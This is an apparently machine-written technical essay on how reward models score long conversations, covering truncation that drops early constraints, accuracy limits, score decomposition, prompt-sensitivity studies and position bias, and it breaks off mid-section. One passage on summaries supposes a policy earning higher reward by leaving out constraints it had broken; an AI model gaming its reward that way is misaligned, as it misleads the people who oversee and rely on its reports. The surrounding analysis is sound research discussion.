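Left truncation keeps the request, the candidate reply and the ten turns before them, so the input looks like a normal conversation except that it starts in the middle of a reply. It removes the allergy and the word limit in turn 12, when the conversation reaches 2,160 tokens and the first 112 no longer fit. The reward model could therefore penalise an almond recipe because of the allergy in turn 11 but not in turn 12. Any system message from the developer disappears even earlier, because the chat template puts it before the first turn.

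Left truncation can also give the two candidates different histories, because each candidate's sequence is truncated separately. Suppose the almond recipe is 465 tokens long, 360 more than the posset, and the user asks for a dessert in turn 11. The posset's sequence is 1,980 tokens, so it fits in full, including the allergy. The almond recipe's sequence is 2,340 tokens, so truncation removes the first 292, including all of turn 1. The reward model then scores the safe reply with the allergy in its input and the dangerous one without it. Developers can keep the histories identical by cutting the history once, with enough room for the longer candidate, but in this example that would remove the allergy from both sequences.

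A window of recent turns cuts between turns instead of in the middle of a reply, but it still loses turn 1. Keeping turn 1 along with the ten latest turns would preserve the allergy and take about as much space as left truncation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to fit conversations into a text-embedding model. When a history had more than four turns, they kept only the first and the most recent exchanges, because the opening turn often states the initial problem. This method would still lose a constraint that the user adds in turn 5, such as a broken oven.

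### Cutting from the end

Right truncation keeps the allergy but removes both candidate replies. The two sequences differ only in the last reply, so after the cut they are identical and get the same score. If a tie counts as an error, accuracy on such pairs is zero. Such a pair has no effect in training because its loss is the same whatever the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, every reply to that history would get the same score, so the reward would not favour any of them.

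When a conversation is slightly too long, truncation cuts off the end of the last reply, and the reward model bases its score on a token in the middle of that reply. Nikulkov's experiments showed that most ordinary reward models perform close to chance when scoring from halfway through a reply.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models select training data across different prompts. They used right truncation, which kept only the first 4,096 tokens of each input. At 180 tokens per turn, this limit would cut off part of the last reply in a 23-turn conversation and all of it in a 24-turn conversation. It probably did little harm in their tests, where most prompts had a single turn, but reusing it on long dialogues would be a serious problem. Some of the models they tested are built on Llama 3.1, which can take 128,000 tokens, but a large context window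 doesn't help if the scoring code has a lower limit.

The *Poolwise* protocol also records ties. Many exact ties between different replies suggest right truncation. Left truncation is harder to detect because the scores still differ and look normal.

### The best possible accuracy without the constraint

When a constraint is missing from the input, even a perfect reward model has a limited accuracy. Take a set of conversations that look identical after the cut and have the same two candidate replies. In a share p of them, the user mentioned a nut allergy in the missing part, and the posset is the better reply. In the rest, there was no allergy, and the almond recipe is better. The reward model gets the same input every time, so it can't tell these cases apart. If it ranks the posset first with probability q, then

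accuracy = q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p)

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two:

accuracy ≤ max(p, 1 − p)

If half of the users have an allergy, the limit on accuracy is 50%, and more training or a larger model can't raise it. If one in ten has an allergy, the limit is 90%, but a model can reach it only by always ranking the almond recipe first, which is wrong for every user with an allergy.

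Bradley-Terry training on truncated pairs leads to the same result. If p is the share of users with the allergy, the loss is lowest when the posset's score minus the almond recipe's score equals log(p / (1 − p)). At p = 0.1, the posset scores 2.2 points lower. The reward model learns how common the allergy is and, for every user, favors the reply that suits the majority.

Clues in the remaining text can raise the limit on accuracy. Suppose half of the users have an allergy, and the later turns contain evidence about it, such as the user turning down a pecan pie. If this evidence puts the probability of an allergy at 90% in half of the conversations and 10% in the other half, the limit rises from 50% to 90%. In general, the limit is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over the remaining texts, where p is the probability of an allergy given each text. The word limit probably leaves more clues than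 the allergy, because ten short replies in a row suggest that the user asked for short replies.

A benchmark average can easily hide this problem. Suppose a reward model ranks 85% of ordinary pairs correctly, but 5% of the benchmark's pairs depend on a missing constraint, without which either response is equally likely to be the better one (p = 0.5). The model can expect to rank at most half of those pairs correctly. If it reaches that limit, its overall accuracy falls only to 83.25%. With several hundred pairs, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

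### Length limits in practice

The common alternative to truncating long training examples is to drop them. Truncation can remove the reason a response was labeled chosen or rejected while leaving the label in place. Dropping long examples avoids this mismatch, but the model then isn't trained on long conversations, even though developers may later use it to score them.

By default, the reward trainer in TRL, an open-source training library, drops a pair of sequences if either is longer than 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Reward Modeling*. An April 2025 version of the page lists the same limit. Developers can raise the limit or turn it off, but those who keep the default could lose a lot of data. In the HelpSteer3 dataset, the history and one reply together average about 4,300 characters, or roughly 1,080 tokens at four characters per token, which is above the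 limit. The rule also favours short replies, because one long reply is enough to remove a pair.

OptimalScale's *Reward Modeling*, a tutorial for the LMFlow library, sets an even lower limit, keeping a pair only if both sequences have at most 512 tokens. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs that differ across several turns. In addition to applying a 2,048-token limit, they kept only dialogues of at most five turns from their source dataset. About 73,000 pairs from that dataset remained for training. They also chose three-turn test conversations to fit the token limit, so their results can't show whether the method helps in turn 12 or turn 20.

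The examples for OpenRLHF, another open-source library, use a higher limit of 8,192 tokens. This maximum appears in the reward-model command in *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* and in the *RL Training Guide*, where it applies to a server that scores replies during reinforcement learning. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists no default but specifies that the maximum covers the prompt and the reply together. During reinforcement learning, unless the developer caps replies separately, the policy can use only the tokens that the prompt leaves free. With a maximum of 8,192 tokens, a history of 8,000 would leave 192 for the reply.

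The next table converts these limits into turns of 180 tokens.

| Source | Use | Limit in tokens | Last turn that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptimalScale | Training example | 512 | 2 |
| Hugging Face | Training default | 1,024 | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Training and testing | 2,048 | 11 |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | Scoring | 4,096 | 22 |
| OpenRLHF | Training example | 8,192 | 45 |

Only the last two limits can fit the whole dessert conversation. With TRL's default, a reward model would never be trained on a reply later than turn 5 of a conversation like this one.

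Libraries also differ in how they handle over-long text when they train the policy. An older version of verl's *Config Explanation* sets truncation to "error" and leaves the filter for over-long prompts off, so a prompt that is too long stops the run and alerts the developer to the problem. TRL's trainer for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, cuts the text without warning. Hugging Face removed the option to choose which end to cut, and the trainer now always keeps the start. If the history alone fills the limit, both replies are cut and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

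### The case for removing earlier replies

Dropping the assistant's earlier replies saves a lot of space. In the dessert conversation, the user's messages and the posset come to 1,605 tokens, and the total would still be under the 2,048 limit with the 465-token almond recipe in place of the posset. The allergy and the word limit remain because the user stated them.

Huang and colleagues tested whether assistants need their earlier replies. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and had four models answer each user message from the second turn on, both with the full history and with shorter versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the answers on quality and on whether they stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's judgments and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

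The researchers counted a shorter history as comparable to the full one if it led to answers that were at least as good, within sampling error, or if the gap between the two confidence intervals was at most ten percentage points. By this fairly generous standard, answer quality was comparable for three of the four models when each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, and also for three when only the previous exchange was kept. Quality was comparable for only one model with all the user's messages but none of the replies, and for none with no history at all. The answers stayed on topic comparably well for all four models with either the summaries or the previous exchange, and for two with the user's messages alone.

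Many messages don't depend on the history. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the user messages after the first turn, and it labeled 36.4% of them as new requests that made sense on their own. Earlier replies can also make later ones worse. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from its earlier reply that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out of the input.

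Huang and colleagues found this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. The carry-over disappeared in all 96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there. A test on 103 maths problems is more convincing because the answers are either right or wrong. Accuracy dropped when the user revealed each problem piece by piece over several turns, and removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the loss.

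These results support shorter histories for assistants in typical conversations, but they don't show that losing an early constraint is harmless. An assistant given only the previous exchange would lose the mention of the nut allergy by turn 3. This method still did well on average, probably because few messages in these conversations depended on something so far back. Some did, and GPT-5 criticised one reply for ignoring the user's earlier request to reserve two hard drives for backups.

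### Why a judge needs the earlier replies

A reward model can't detect a contradiction if one of the conflicting statements is missing from its input, even though an assistant can often answer well without knowing what it said before. Suppose the assistant planned the dinner in turn 7 and scheduled the main course for 7:30. In turn 20, one candidate says to serve the posset after the 7:30 main course, and the other says after the 8:30 main course. The user never typed either time. If the input contains only the user's messages, both times are equally plausible, so p is 0.5 and no reward model can do better than 50% on such pairs.

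A judge also needs to see the assistant's old mistakes to tell whether a new reply deals with them, even though those mistakes can distract an assistant. If the assistant gave a wrong baking temperature in turn 15, a good reply in turn 20 might point out the mistake and correct it. A worse reply might give the right temperature without mentioning the change, leaving the user with two conflicting instructions. Without turn 15, the correction looks like an unnecessary apology, and the worse reply looks cleaner.

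Some requests also make no sense without the earlier reply. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working." Without the list, a reward model can't tell whether a candidate replaces the right reference. About a third of the user messages in the study referred to earlier turns without giving concrete feedback, though some referred to the user's own text.

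Huang and colleagues also tested how the judge's input affects its verdicts. They had GPT-5 compare the same answers again, this time with only the user's earlier messages. GPT-5 had rated the answers written without the assistant's earlier replies somewhat lower in quality when it saw the full conversation, but now it often rated them about equal to the answers written with the full history.

The researchers ran this check because the earlier replies might distract the judge as well as the assistant. But without them, the judge may also have lacked information it needed to recognise a better answer. For example, a judge that can't see the code from turn 3 can't credit an answer for building on it correctly. Only labels from people who had read the whole conversation could show which explanation is right. The results might also differ for a trained reward model, since GPT-5 is an LLM judge.

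### Summaries and retrieval

A summary can keep information from the whole conversation in a small space, but what it loses depends on what gets summarized. Huang and colleagues' version keeps the user's messages word for word and shortens only the assistant's replies. This preserves the constraints the user stated but can drop details from the assistant's replies. For example, the summary "The assistant planned a dinner schedule" leaves out the 7:30 main course, which again hides the contradiction.

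Many coding assistants, including Claude Code and Codex, summarize the early part of a conversation when they run out of space. A summary of this kind can also lose the user's constraints. Suppose it keeps an existing allergy with probability s and never invents one. Even a perfect reward model would then have an accuracy of at most

p · s + max( p · (1 − s), 1 − p )

The first term covers conversations where the summary mentions the allergy. In the others, the summary doesn't show whether the user had no allergy or the allergy was left out, so the reward model can do no better than assume the more likely case. If half the users have an allergy and the summary keeps it 90% of the time, the limit rises from 50% to 95%. If the summary keeps it half the time, the limit is 75%.

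A summary written in turn 10 has to keep details that may not matter until turn 20. A passing remark that the user's oven is broken may not seem as important to keep as an allergy. The verified summaries that helped answering models in the 100-turn dialogues contained exact information that a program could check, but a summary of an ordinary conversation may not. If the policy writes the summary that its own reward model reads, it could also earn a higher score by leaving out constraints that it had broken.

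Huang and colleagues suggest combining summaries with retrieval, in which the system stores the full conversation and loads earlier passages only when needed. The same formula applies, with s as the probability that retrieval finds the allergy. A search for passages similar to the dessert request might return earlier recipes but miss the allergy, because the request doesn't mention nuts. Retrieval for a reward model has the advantage that it can also search with the candidate replies, and "almond" is much closer to "nut allergy" than "dessert" is. Both candidates should then be judged with all the retrieved passages, or the reward model would again compare replies to different histories.

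It is also difficult to predict when the history should be included. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5 would prefer an answer written with the full history to one written from the user's messages alone. Its F1 score was only 0.61 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of these cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Still, when the classifier decided whether to include the earlier replies, the system kept over 99% of the full-history performance with 87% of the tokens. A reward model would need a separate test, because the classifier was trained to predict which answer is better, not whether a judge needs the history to recognise the better answer.

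## Why a trained score can ignore earlier turns

A reward model can score the almond cake above the lemon posset even when its input includes the whole conversation. The training loss falls whenever the chosen reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's, and a model can often widen that gap using only the two replies.

### Three parts of a score

Any score for a reply y after a history h splits into three parts:

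r(h, y) = a(y) + b(h, y) + c(h)

The first part, a(y), depends only on the reply and can reward qualities such as length, detail or good formatting. The last part, c(h), shifts the scores of all replies to one history equally. For instance, a model might give every reply in a conversation about tax law a slightly lower score. Only the middle part, b(h, y), can reflect a clash between almonds in the reply and an allergy mentioned in turn 1. The split is unique if b averages zero over histories for each reply and over replies for each history, and c absorbs any overall constant.

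In a final-turn pair, the two replies share a history, so the gap between their scores is

r(h, y⁺) − r(h, y⁻) = [a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)] + [b(h, y⁺) − b(h, y⁻)]

The shift c(h) cancels, so pairwise training doesn't constrain it and pairwise accuracy can't detect it. The loss weights the two bracketed terms equally, so a model can fit a label with either.

### Easy pairs use up the training signal

A pair's influence on the model's weights is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap.

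| Gap Δ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

At the start of training, the gap is near zero and the weight is 0.5. Suppose the model learns that detailed replies usually win, and a(y) alone brings the gap on a typical pair to 3. The weight is now 0.047, and 93% of the loss is gone. If b added another point to the gap, the loss would fall by only 0.030, compared with 0.380 at the start. Even if the history contains an excellent reason to prefer the chosen reply, learning it would barely reduce the loss.

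The part of the score that depends only on the reply probably grows first because its features recur. Detail and good formatting help to identify the preferred reply in thousands of pairs, whereas the connection between almonds and a nut allergy may matter in a handful. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, add that different training pairs typically contain different replies. A model could therefore fit the labels while ignoring the prompts completely.

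Pairs get much more weight when judging by the replies alone gives the wrong ranking. If a(y) favours the almond cake by 3, the gap for the dessert pair is −3 and its weight is 0.953, twenty times that of a pair already ranked correctly with a gap of 3. If 5% of the training pairs are like this and a(y) ranks the other 95% correctly with a gap of 3, the 5% supply about half of the total gradient weight. The Bradley-Terry loss can therefore teach a model to use the history if the data contain enough such pairs.

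Even then, the model may learn a false rule, such as that cake recipes deserve low scores. It can't learn such a rule if the same two replies appear with two histories and opposite labels. Suppose the posset wins when the user has an allergy and the cake wins when the user doesn't. A fixed lead of 3 for either reply gives an average loss of 1.55, worse than the 0.693 from no lead, so only b can reduce the loss. Ordinary preference data rarely include such examples, because annotators usually compare two replies once, after one history.

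A model with no b term makes the same mistakes as one whose input lacks the history. Its accuracy therefore has the same limit, max(p, 1 − p), as in the previous section, although here more suitable training could raise that limit.

### Separating the prompt-free reward

Mao and colleagues tested how much a trained reward model depends on its prompts. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a scalar reward model, to rescore pairs from two of its training datasets after replacing each prompt with others from the same data. The score gaps between chosen and rejected replies stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the model could reproduce most of its training labels without the right prompt. Scoring one reply higher isn't always an error in this test, because the better-written reply may still deserve a higher score when the prompt has nothing to do with either.

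The team divides a score into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the reply, and a prompt-related reward, which is everything else. For two replies, let Δr(x) be the model's gap under prompt x and d the prompt-free gap. They choose d so that

average over x of σ( Δr(x) − d ) = 1/2

After d is subtracted, the model favors neither reply on average across prompts, so any preference it shows depends on the specific prompt. The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced these two replies. It falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds the right value of d without a second model.

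The formula comes from two conditions on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing the preference from the prompt-related part should not help predict the model's prompt-free preference, and the prompt-free part should contain nothing more than that prompt-free preference. A useless split could meet both conditions by making the two gaps infinite with opposite signs, because neither label would ever vary. Mao and colleagues rule this out by also requiring the prompt-related label to vary as much as possible, and they prove that the d above solves the resulting problem.

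Suppose a reward model scores the posset 2 points higher than the cake when the user has an allergy, and 4 points lower when the user doesn't. If both histories get equal weight, the posset's prompt-free gap is −1, and the history raises or lowers the total gap by 3. If two out of three histories lack the allergy, the prompt-free gap is about −2.9, which is closer to the majority case than the plain average of −2.

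Mao and colleagues use this gap to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they compute d for every pair in a batch, sort the values into a low and a high cluster, and update the model only on pairs below a running threshold between the two. Pairs above the threshold return to the pool and can be considered again a limited number of times. If a high-d pair already has a large total gap, its gradient is tiny, so skipping it changes little. If its prompt-related gap is small, another update would mostly strengthen the preference that ignores the prompt.

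Two small experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model show the effect. For the first, the team used SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences, to build a dataset in which the longer reply won 80% of the time. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned to prefer longer replies and averaged 50.6% on RewardBench. With the selection rule, it averaged 55.8%. Guessing gets about 50% on this benchmark, so both scores are weak and the second experiment is more informative.

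In that experiment, the team took half of the SHP pairs and added a copy of each with the labels reversed. Each copied prompt ended with a request for the longest or shortest possible reply, which justified the reversal. Much as in the dessert example, the added constraint should reverse the ranking of the same two replies. With ordinary training, the model's prompt-free part came to score the originally rejected replies higher, and its RewardBench average fell to 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. With the selection rule, the average was 51.6%. Adding reversed pairs was therefore not enough to make ordinary training produce a model that used the prompt properly. RewardBench also doesn't measure whether the model trained with the selection rule followed the length instructions, and those instructions came right before the reply instead of nineteen turns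 earlier.

On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the rule raised the RewardBench average of a Llama-3-8B reward model from 72% to 82%, and that of a Mistral-7B model from 66% to 75%. RRM, an earlier method that adds constructed prompt-reply pairs to the data, reached 77% and 70%. An assistant trained with the new reward model also improved more on the second turn of MT-Bench than on the first, but this is only indirect evidence about the reward model and covers just two turns. The method assumes that the reward is the sum of its two parts. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every model, so they use the split to select pairs and don't use the prompt-related part as the score.

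Lu and colleagues proposed another repair in April 2026, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski group it with RRM and the work of Mao and colleagues as research that uses reward gaps to test for mismatched prompts. Gaps suit this purpose because any shift common to both replies cancels out, leaving only a mismatch specific to one of them. A repair for dialogue would need to apply the same comparison to individual early turns, because replacing the whole prompt also changes the latest request.

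### Maths solutions without the question

Removing the question can change a reward model's scores surprisingly little. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each of at least several hundred maths problems and scored them with parts of the input missing. On four benchmarks, deleting the question generally changed the scores less than deleting the first or second half of the solution. Deleting every step except the final answer changed them most.

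The rankings changed little too. A 7-billion-parameter model generated several solutions per problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model picked one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four benchmarks. Without selection, the average was 64.4%.

| Solutions to choose from | Full input | No question | No first half of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
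| 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 |

With sixteen candidates, the reward model kept about four-fifths of its benefit without the question. But the full benefit was only 2.1 points, so this comparison can't separate the conditions very precisely.

Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed the scores more than removing the questions did. Replacing the numbers in the right question with random ones changed the scores even more, especially on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The model therefore did use the question when it had one. A likely reason it could do without the question is that a worked solution repeats most of the question's content, including its numbers.

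Replies in a conversation often don't repeat the constraints that apply to them. The almond recipe, for example, gives no hint of the allergy in turn 1. Conversely, a reward model might score a reply higher for seeming attentive because it opens with "Since you can't eat nuts", even if the user never said so.

These experiments use single-turn maths problems. Unlike the other reward models in this section, the ones tested here were trained to predict whether a solution or step is correct, without preference pairs. The cancellation of c(h) and the saturation of easy pairs therefore can't explain the result, but a model could still learn a shortcut through the reply under any loss.

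### Evidence that the prompt does matter

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide the strongest evidence that reward models do not simply ignore prompts. They scored replies from the HelpSteer dataset with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then averaged the scores for each prompt. These averages correlated with the average human ratings across prompts at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

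This shows that the prompt carries useful information, but not that the information helps to rank two replies. A prompt's average score includes c(h), which cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. A model that learned to give lower scores to all replies to difficult prompts could produce the same correlation with no b.

The penalties for wrong prompts are better evidence about b. The researchers took replies from HelpSteer2, scored each with its own prompt and with other prompts, and measured how far the score dropped, in standard deviations of the original scores. Since the reply stays the same, a(y) cancels. Because the other prompts are drawn at random, differences in c(h) should roughly average out over the dataset, leaving b. The table gives the range of drops across the six models.

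| Prompt that replaces the original | Average drop in score |
|---|---|
| Random prompt | 1.09–3.65 |
| Most similar prompt by text embedding | 1.16–3.31 |
| Related prompt that asks for something else | 1.08–2.55 |
| Narrower question within the original | 0.70–1.29 |
| Broader question that includes the original | 0.67–1.19 |

Replies scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four random ones in 88% to 99% of cases, where chance is 20%. With the same stock sentence in place of every reply, the original prompt scored highest only 19% to 21% of the time. The scores therefore depended on the match between reply and prompt, not just on the prompt. Each of the last two rows covers fewer than 200 prompts, all single-turn.

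These results are compatible with the unchanged gaps Mao and colleagues found. Suppose the posset scores 2 and the cake 3 after the dessert request, and −1 and 0 after a question about tax. Each has lost three points for being off topic, but the cake still scores one point higher. Two candidates that both answer the request get roughly the same credit for relevance, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, much as c(h) does. A model can therefore be very sensitive to whether a reply fits the prompt and still have little basis for choosing between two replies that both fit.

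The penalties also shrink as the replacement prompt gets closer to the original. Adding or removing a nut allergy nineteen turns back leaves the latest request unchanged, so it changes the topic even less than the narrower and broader questions do. A test that swaps the whole prompt wouldn't reveal whether b depends mostly on the latest user message and hardly at all on turn 1.

The training objective affects the size of the penalty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different objectives, using five random seeds for each. The table shows the average drop with random prompts.

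| Training objective | 0.6B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on the preference | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin from the ratings | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Predicting each reply's rating | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Predicting 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected | 0.71 | 1.95 |

The margin loss subtracts the difference in human ratings from the score gap before computing the loss. If the ratings differ by two points, a pair with a score gap of 3 keeps a gradient weight of 0.269 instead of 0.047, so it trains the model for longer. The larger penalty fits the saturation argument. But the last row shows that changing the form of the loss isn't enough, because predicting bare labels gave the smallest penalties. Graded ratings probably help because they contain more information than a choice between two replies. The results for individual seeds overlap somewhat.

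### Reading the score from one token or many

Most scalar models compute the score at the last token, often a marker that ends the reply. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed this marker, the random-prompt penalty fell sharply in four of the five core models that use one. In Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it dropped from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51. The unfamiliar format may explain part of the drop, but the score's sensitivity to whether the reply matches the prompt clearly depends on this position. Right truncation that removes only the marker could therefore make the score much less sensitive to the prompt.

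The main alternative is pooling, which combines the hidden states of many tokens, either as a plain average (mean pooling) or with learned weights (attention pooling). Tokens from early turns then enter the score directly, but their hidden states contain nothing about how well the reply fits. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden states in turn 1 are the same whichever reply follows.

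Suppose a model averages all 3,600 tokens of the dessert conversation with the posset and multiplies the result by a list of weights. The 105 reply tokens make up 2.9% of the average. The rest comes from the history and the markers, whose contribution would be the same for another reply of equal length, so it acts like c(h). The model can still compare the reply with the allergy only at the reply's own tokens or the marker after them. Averaging over those tokens could help if the network detects the clash at "almond" and loses that signal before the end, but a long recipe would dilute it.

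*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) compares ways of reading the score after training on the HelpSteer3 preference pairs. Its own method adds a few small network layers, then mixes last-token, mean and attention pooling in proportions that depend on the input. Each table cell gives accuracy on RM-Bench, then on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

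| Base model | Last token | Mean of all tokens | AdaJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 / 55.1 | 54.7 / 55.7 | 59.8 / 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.6 / 62.3 | 69.4 / 64.0 | 70.8 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 / 63.1 | 67.3 / 63.4 | 71.1 / 66.0 |

Neither simple method is consistently better than the other. AdaJudge outperforms both throughout, but some of its lead comes from its extra layers. On Qwen3-4B with those layers, attention pooling alone scored 69.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.8% for the full mixture. The mixture gave the last token a fairly small share of the weight in every subject area, which suggests that other positions held useful evidence.

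A second comparison favours the last token. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores replies using simple linear readouts attached to a frozen reward model, one for each of five qualities. Averaged over two model sizes and four benchmarks, readouts from the end-of-turn token reached 66.5%, readouts from the mean of the reply's tokens reached 64.9%, and readouts from both reached 67.0%. The team had first trained the underlying network as an ordinary scalar reward model, which probably concentrated the useful information at the end.

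One of the five readouts is meant to measure compliance with the user's requirements, so it should depend heavily on the prompt. To test the readouts, the team edited 200 good replies to worsen one quality at a time. The compliance score fell by 0.63 points when the edits targeted compliance and by 0.86 when they targeted clarity. Unclear writing can break formatting requirements, and the clarity edits may have been more severe, which could explain the larger drop. Still, the compliance score can evidently fall for reasons visible in the reply alone.

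None of the benchmarks in these two comparisons specifically tests whether the score reflects a constraint given early in a long dialogue. Changing the readout improves accuracy by a few points on other tasks, but it is unknown whether it makes the score depend more on turn 1.

Tang and colleagues examined attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They found that in long inputs, existing reward models failed to link the replies with the parts of the context that mattered for judging them. They blame training that focuses more on qualities of the reply, such as helpfulness and safety, than on its consistency with the context.

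This fits the decomposition, but it is weaker evidence than changing the input and measuring the score. Information can reach the last token indirectly, through other tokens, so the model may have it even when the direct link is weak, and information with a strong link may still not affect the score. The attention patterns also don't establish that training on short, reply-focused pairs is the cause, since an underlying language model that struggles with long inputs could produce the same patterns.

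### Removing the history from real dialogues

Only one of these experiments removes earlier turns from real conversations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the 163 multi-turn prompts in the HelpSteer2 validation set and rescored the final replies with only the last user message as context. Scores moved up or down by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 14 reward models, and by 0.63 to 0.70 across three LLM judges. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the scores of seven of the reward models by only 0.12 to 0.23, on a broader set of prompts.

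Scores therefore do respond to earlier turns, but the shifts combine b with c(h). If removing the history raises both candidates' scores by one point, their ranking stays the same. Some of the movement may not reflect the content of the conversation. Removing only the assistant's earlier replies moved one model's scores by 1.40 standard deviations, twice as much as removing the entire history before the last message. A likely cause is the unusual format, with several user messages in a row.

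The term c(h) cancels algebraically for any final-turn pair, and the gradient always shrinks once a pair has a large gap. The rest of the argument is still an inference for dialogue, because none of these studies measured how often a(y) alone separates multi-turn training pairs or how much of b comes from early turns.

Researchers could answer part of this question with the HelpSteer2 conversations, because each has two rated replies. They could score both replies twice, once with the full history and once with only the last message, then count how often the ranking changes and how often the change agrees with the human ratings. If accuracy stayed the same without the history, either the models weren't using it or these pairs didn't require it. Researchers could find out which by testing pairs like the posset and the cake, where one sentence in turn 1 reverses the right answer.

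## Where in the conversation the flaw lies

A model that uses the history may still give some parts of it more weight than others. Researchers use the term "position bias" for several effects of this kind, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. The table lists four of them, with a test for each based on the dessert conversation.

| Effect | What the test changes | What stays the same | Sign of the effect |
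|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate order | Which recipe the judge reads first | The history and both recipes | The verdict switches to the other recipe |
| Turn of the flaw | The turn that contains a given mistake | The mistake and all other turns | The mistake costs more in one turn than in another |
| Earlier verdicts | The judge's answers about unrelated items before this one | The item to judge | The verdict differs from the one after a fresh start |
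| Final-turn rule | Whether earlier replies can earn credit | The transcript and the judge | The score changes |

A scalar reward model normally scores each candidate in a separate pass, so candidate order and earlier verdicts can't affect it. Evaluators choose the final-turn rule deliberately, so it isn't a bias in the model. Of these factors, only the turn where the flaw appears could bias a scalar model, although most of the evidence on this comes from LLM judges.

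### Which candidate comes first

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested how the order of two very similar answers affects LLM judges. GPT-3.5 answered each opening question in MT-Bench twice, and three judges compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude v1 on 23.8%. All three leaned towards the first answer. Claude v1 favoured it on 75.0% of the pairs, but much of this bias was towards the name "Assistant A" rather than the position, since the share fell to 11.2% when the team renamed the assistants in the prompt.

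The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders. Suppose a judge prefers the posset to the cake by q on quality alone, and adds a bonus s to whichever recipe comes first. The posset's lead is q + s when it comes first and q − s when it comes second, so the verdict flips if s is larger than q. Averaging the two leads gives q, so it removes a constant bonus, but not one that depends on what the replies contain. Zheng and colleagues instead declared a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. They also suggest assigning the order at random, which works for averages over many pairs but not for a single verdict.

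Which slot a judge favours can depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four LLM judges compare summaries of similar length for 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders 52 times as often as it picked the second slot in both. With the article after the summaries, it picked the second slot 3.6 times as often as the first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A researcher who tested only one layout could have found that the same judge favoured the first candidate or the last, depending on the layout.

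Letting the judges answer "equal" and adding a reflection step cut the disagreements between orders by 44% to 65%. The effect may also be smaller when candidates differ more. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken multi-turn dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 4.7% bias towards the response at the top, while human judges had a 1.8% bias in the other direction.

### Which turn contains the flaw

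The most systematic test of how the position of a flaw affects judgments is *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026). LALMs are large audio-language models, which can take speech as well as text. The test starts with 100 safe synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. Each turn is one speaker's utterance, so the longest dialogues have about five exchanges. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories such as harassment and deception and at five levels of severity, and the other turns stayed the same. With 40 versions of each of about 600 turns, the benchmark has 24,000 variants. Five human raters checked a sample and marked 97% of the unsafe dialogues as unsafe, along with 15% of the safe ones.

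Each judge gave every dialogue a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Ivry and Watanabe define a judge's sensitivity as the smallest average drop in score at any level of severity:

sensitivity = min over i of (s₀ − sᵢ)

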